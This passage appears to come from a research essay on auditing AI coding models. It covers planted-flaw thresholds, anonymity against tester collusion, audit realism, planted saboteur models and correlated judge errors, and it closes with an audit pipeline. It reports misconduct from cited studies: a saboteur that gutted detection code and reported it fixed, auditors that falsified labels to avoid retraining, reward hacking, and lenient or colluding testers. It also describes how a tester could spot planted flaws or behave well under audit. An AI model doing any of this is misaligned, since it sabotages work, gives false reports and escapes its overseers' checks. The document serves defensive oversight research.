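Anonymity reduces the risk further, because a target that can't tell who wrote a harsh test can't retaliate against its author, and the threshold returns to 2. A model may still recognise another's style, and a pool could punish collectively if every model that received a harsh test became harsh towards everyone. Copies that expect each other to reason alike can collude without identifying their partners, as long as they know that the pool consists of copies. These conclusions come from the game, and experiments would be needed to show whether real testers behave this way.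 Anonymity also hides the target's track record from the tester, who might have used it to decide where to look for faults.

### How many flaws to plant

The safeguards above make dishonest testing less attractive or less harmful, but they don't reveal whether a particular tester is honest. To find out, a developer can insert known flaws into some of the programs, keep the list of flaws secret, and see whether the tester reports them.

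Let q be the share of flaws that are planted. Skipping a real flaw gains the tester b, and skipping a planted one costs it L. If the tester can't tell the two kinds apart, skipping a flaw brings an average of

(1 − q)b − qL.

Honest testing is better when this is negative, which means

q > b/(b + L).

Here b is what the tester gains from leniency, including any favours the target can return, minus the reward it gives up by not reporting the flaw. If b = 1 and the penalty L = 9, the threshold is 10%, or one planted flaw for every nine real ones. If programs contain two real flaws on average, the developer has to plant slightly more than one flaw in every five programs. Raising the penalty to 99 would lower the threshold to 1%.

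The earlier collusion-proof contract also used a penalty, but that penalty applied only if a missed fault surfaced in use. With planted flaws, the developer chooses how likely a miss is to be discovered and learns the result immediately. The penalty deters only a tester that is still in training or that cares about the consequences. With a finished model, the developer can use planted flaws to measure how many the tester misses, and stop using it if it misses too many.

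This measurement can expose a useless tester quickly. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two AI verifiers reviewed dossiers of evidence about computer networks. Each of 24 altered dossiers contained one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot. Both verifiers accepted all 24, along with all six clean dossiers. A simple program written to detect those kinds of defect rejected every altered dossier. Such a test needs clean dossiers because a verifier that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

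Planted flaws can also show whether a tester misses a particular coder's mistakes more often than other flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing the tester's miss rate on the coder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted ones. If a tester misses 30% of the coder's known flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. If the tester's failures were independent of the coder's, the ratio would be 1. A high ratio could result from collusion, a shared blind spot, or planted flaws that were easier to find. The separate session described earlier, in which the developer rewards the tester for finding faults, can help distinguish these explanations.

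Planting flaws also gives a tester a reason to search. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, analyse companies that pay outsiders to find security bugs. Searching takes effort, and there may be nothing to find. A planted bug with its own prize makes searching more worthwhile and so raises the chance that someone finds a real bug. In one of their examples, with two searchers and a small prize budget, planting a bug raises the company's expected benefit from 0.088 to 0.111. They prove that one planted bug is enough for this purpose, because an easy bug with a prize attracts searchers most efficiently. To deter a tester from hiding the flaws it finds, however, the share of planted flaws must be above the threshold.

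Gersbach and colleagues also suggest that the company publish a cryptographic commitment in advance. This works like a sealed envelope and lets the company prove later that it planted the bug. An AI developer could use the same method if it hired another company's tester and wanted to withhold payment when the tester missed a planted flaw.

The human time required can be modest for short programs. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert checked 12 pairs of clean and flawed material at about five minutes a pair. The expert already knew the proposed flaws, so creating them would take longer.

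Ghanem recounts a larger example, the final of a 2025 US government competition, in which autonomous systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities in open-source software and 18 real ones that were previously unknown. The detection rate for the planted vulnerabilities was 86%, but nobody can calculate one for the real vulnerabilities without knowing how many the systems missed.

### When the tester recognises a planted flaw

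The threshold assumes that the tester can't tell planted flaws from real ones. A tester that recognises a share s of the planted flaws can report those and skip the rest. The developer then needs

q > b/(b + (1 − s)L).

If the tester recognises 80% of the planted flaws as planted, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 36%. If it recognises all of them, no number of planted flaws will deter it, and its perfect score on them will be misleading.

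Such giveaways are easy to overlook. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a code-review study that planted false claims to check the model that scored the reviews. The labels of the planted claims began with "SEED", which would not affect a simple text-matching program but which a language model can recognize as a sign of a fake. The planted claims also came at the end of the list. A later test examined whether the label had influenced the result, but a tester with a reason to cheat could exploit such a label.

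One solution is for a developer to take bugs that the same coder made earlier, and that people have since fixed, and plant them in new versions of the code. These bugs should look like the coder's work because the coder wrote them. A tester might still recognise a bug from its training data, so recent and private bugs are safest.

An audit scenario raises the same problem, because the whole situation is planted. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model one transcript from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was the audit. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so a judge that couldn't tell them apart would produce a rate of 50%.

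In five scenarios with an impossible coding test, the judge failed to identify the ordinary auditor's audits 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code repositories to copy or adapt raised that rate to 32.8%, but the judge still identified the audit about two-thirds of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and the real transcripts came from one researcher's coding sessions.

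Real materials helped much less when the situation was implausible. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate with real materials was close to 0%. Rewriting the instructions alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it further to 19.3%.

More realism does not always increase misbehaviour. Kissane and colleagues found that it did not significantly change how often the target cheated. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor a real code repository lowered reward-hacking scores from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the two auditor–target pairs that had shown much reward hacking. They suggest that the repository may have limited the auditor's imagination, which would make the audit weaker, or that the target cheated less because the task seemed real, which would make the audit more accurate.

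### Planting saboteurs

A developer can test a whole audit by planting a flawed model. Treutlein and colleagues did this at Anthropic in January 2026 with the three saboteurs and two harmless models mentioned earlier, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program for detecting deceptive AI behaviour, made its detection functions return nothing and reported that the program was fixed.

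The auditor was Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who has a similar role in the company's real audits. He used Anthropic's internal version of Petri and didn't know which models were which. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions, and Bowman had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

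Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but they were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder bad behaviour. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The success is only weak evidence that audits would catch hidden sabotage. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to escape detection, and all three sometimes did something so blatant that one transcript was enough to expose them. A careful saboteur would make only mistakes that look honest. An auditor would then have to compare the saboteur's performance over many tasks, which Anthropic has not seen its auditing agents do effectively. A careful saboteur might also behave well whenever it recognised an audit. All the planted saboteurs were targets,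 so the experiment doesn't show whether Bowman would have noticed an *auditor* that held back.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of several versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and made them harder to catch by training them not to confess. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train against confession, which produced 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

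With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The gain largely disappeared for models trained on examples of the behaviour and then given the stronger training against confession.

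### How much do other model families add?

Another family's model can help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine judges from seven families, which decided whether one sentence followed from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

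independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. Judges from the same family were hardly more alike than judges from different families. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, it was 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points less accurate than its best member. But a developer needs the right answers to identify the best judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it still beat every individual judge. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt for an existing one.

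Mixing model families on a judging panel also limits favouritism. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) compared judges from four open-weight families and found that each favoured its own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise results relative to a balanced panel.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a different model as a reviewer helps find more flaws. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. A cheaper Gemini model was no better than Claude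 at reviewing Claude's work. Song couldn't verify that the same-model records were unedited.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), adding a second model to code review made the overall score worse, because the models mostly found the same bugs and the second one added false alarms. In *Pramana* (2026), panels of three reviewers caught at least 96.7% of buggy programs, whether the reviewers came from one model, one model family or several families. On one of the two sets of programs, the single-family panel raised false alarms on 5% of clean programs and the mixed panel on 27.5%. The single-family panel contained larger models, so this difference doesn't show that mixing does harm.

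Programs written by different models also fail together more often than chance would predict, but not always. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote the same missile-defence program, but had AI agents write 48 versions. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which would also mislead a tester. Even so, taking a majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

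*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. That share was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

Models from different developers therefore err independently enough to be useful together, but not enough for a developer to estimate how often they all fail by multiplying their error rates. Which company made a model is also a poor guide to whether to add it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge's errors resembled a large Qwen judge's more than a smaller Qwen judge's did. The gain from replacing a judge ranged from 3 points, when the replacement's errors overlapped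 most with the original's, to 10 points, when they overlapped least. This pattern rests on only six comparisons, but it suggests measuring overlap on planted flaws before choosing a second tester.

### A pipeline for auditing a new model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new coding model sabotages work or cheats on tests. The following design uses the safeguards where they are strongest.

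1. **Prepare planted models.** The developer trains three copies of the new model to have known hidden faults, including at least one that has learned to conceal its fault, and adds a version that has passed earlier audits. Copies of the new model are better than public models such as those in AuditBench, whose style could give them away.
2. **Choose two auditors.** They should be capable models that miss different planted flaws, and at least one should come from another company. The developer doesn't train them on this target's results, so training can't reward them for leniency towards it.
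3. **Hide identities and consequences.** The auditors receive the models in random order under neutral labels. Nobody tells them what will follow from a bad report, because some Claude auditors falsified labels when the truth would have led to retraining.
4. **Vary the scenarios.** Half use real code and tools, to make the audit harder to recognise. The other half leave the auditor free to invent, in case real material narrows its ideas. People write a further set that neither the auditors nor the target has seen.
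5. **Check actions with programs first.** A program can establish whether the target deleted a test or changed a file. Three judges from different families score the rest, after a trial on transcripts with known answers. The trial matters because Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.
6. **Have people read transcripts.** They read the highest-scoring ones, which averages can conceal, and a random sample of those that all three judges passed, since unanimous judges can be wrong.

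The planted copies also limit the incentive to protect the new model. If the new model has a hidden fault and the auditors meet each model equally often, three of the four faulty models are planted, so q is 75%. Honest auditing is then better if L is more than a third of b. If an auditor recognises two of the three planted copies, L must exceed b.

The main costs are the extra training runs, the security needed around the deliberately harmful models planted to test the audit, and the time of people who can judge a suspicious transcript. A developer short of money could drop the third judge before dropping the planted models, because a third correlated vote adds little, while the planted models show how far a clean result should lower suspicion. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance of a hidden fault at 10%. If the audit catches 58% of such faults and never accuses a harmless model,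 a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. If it catches 35.5%, the chance falls only to 6.7%.
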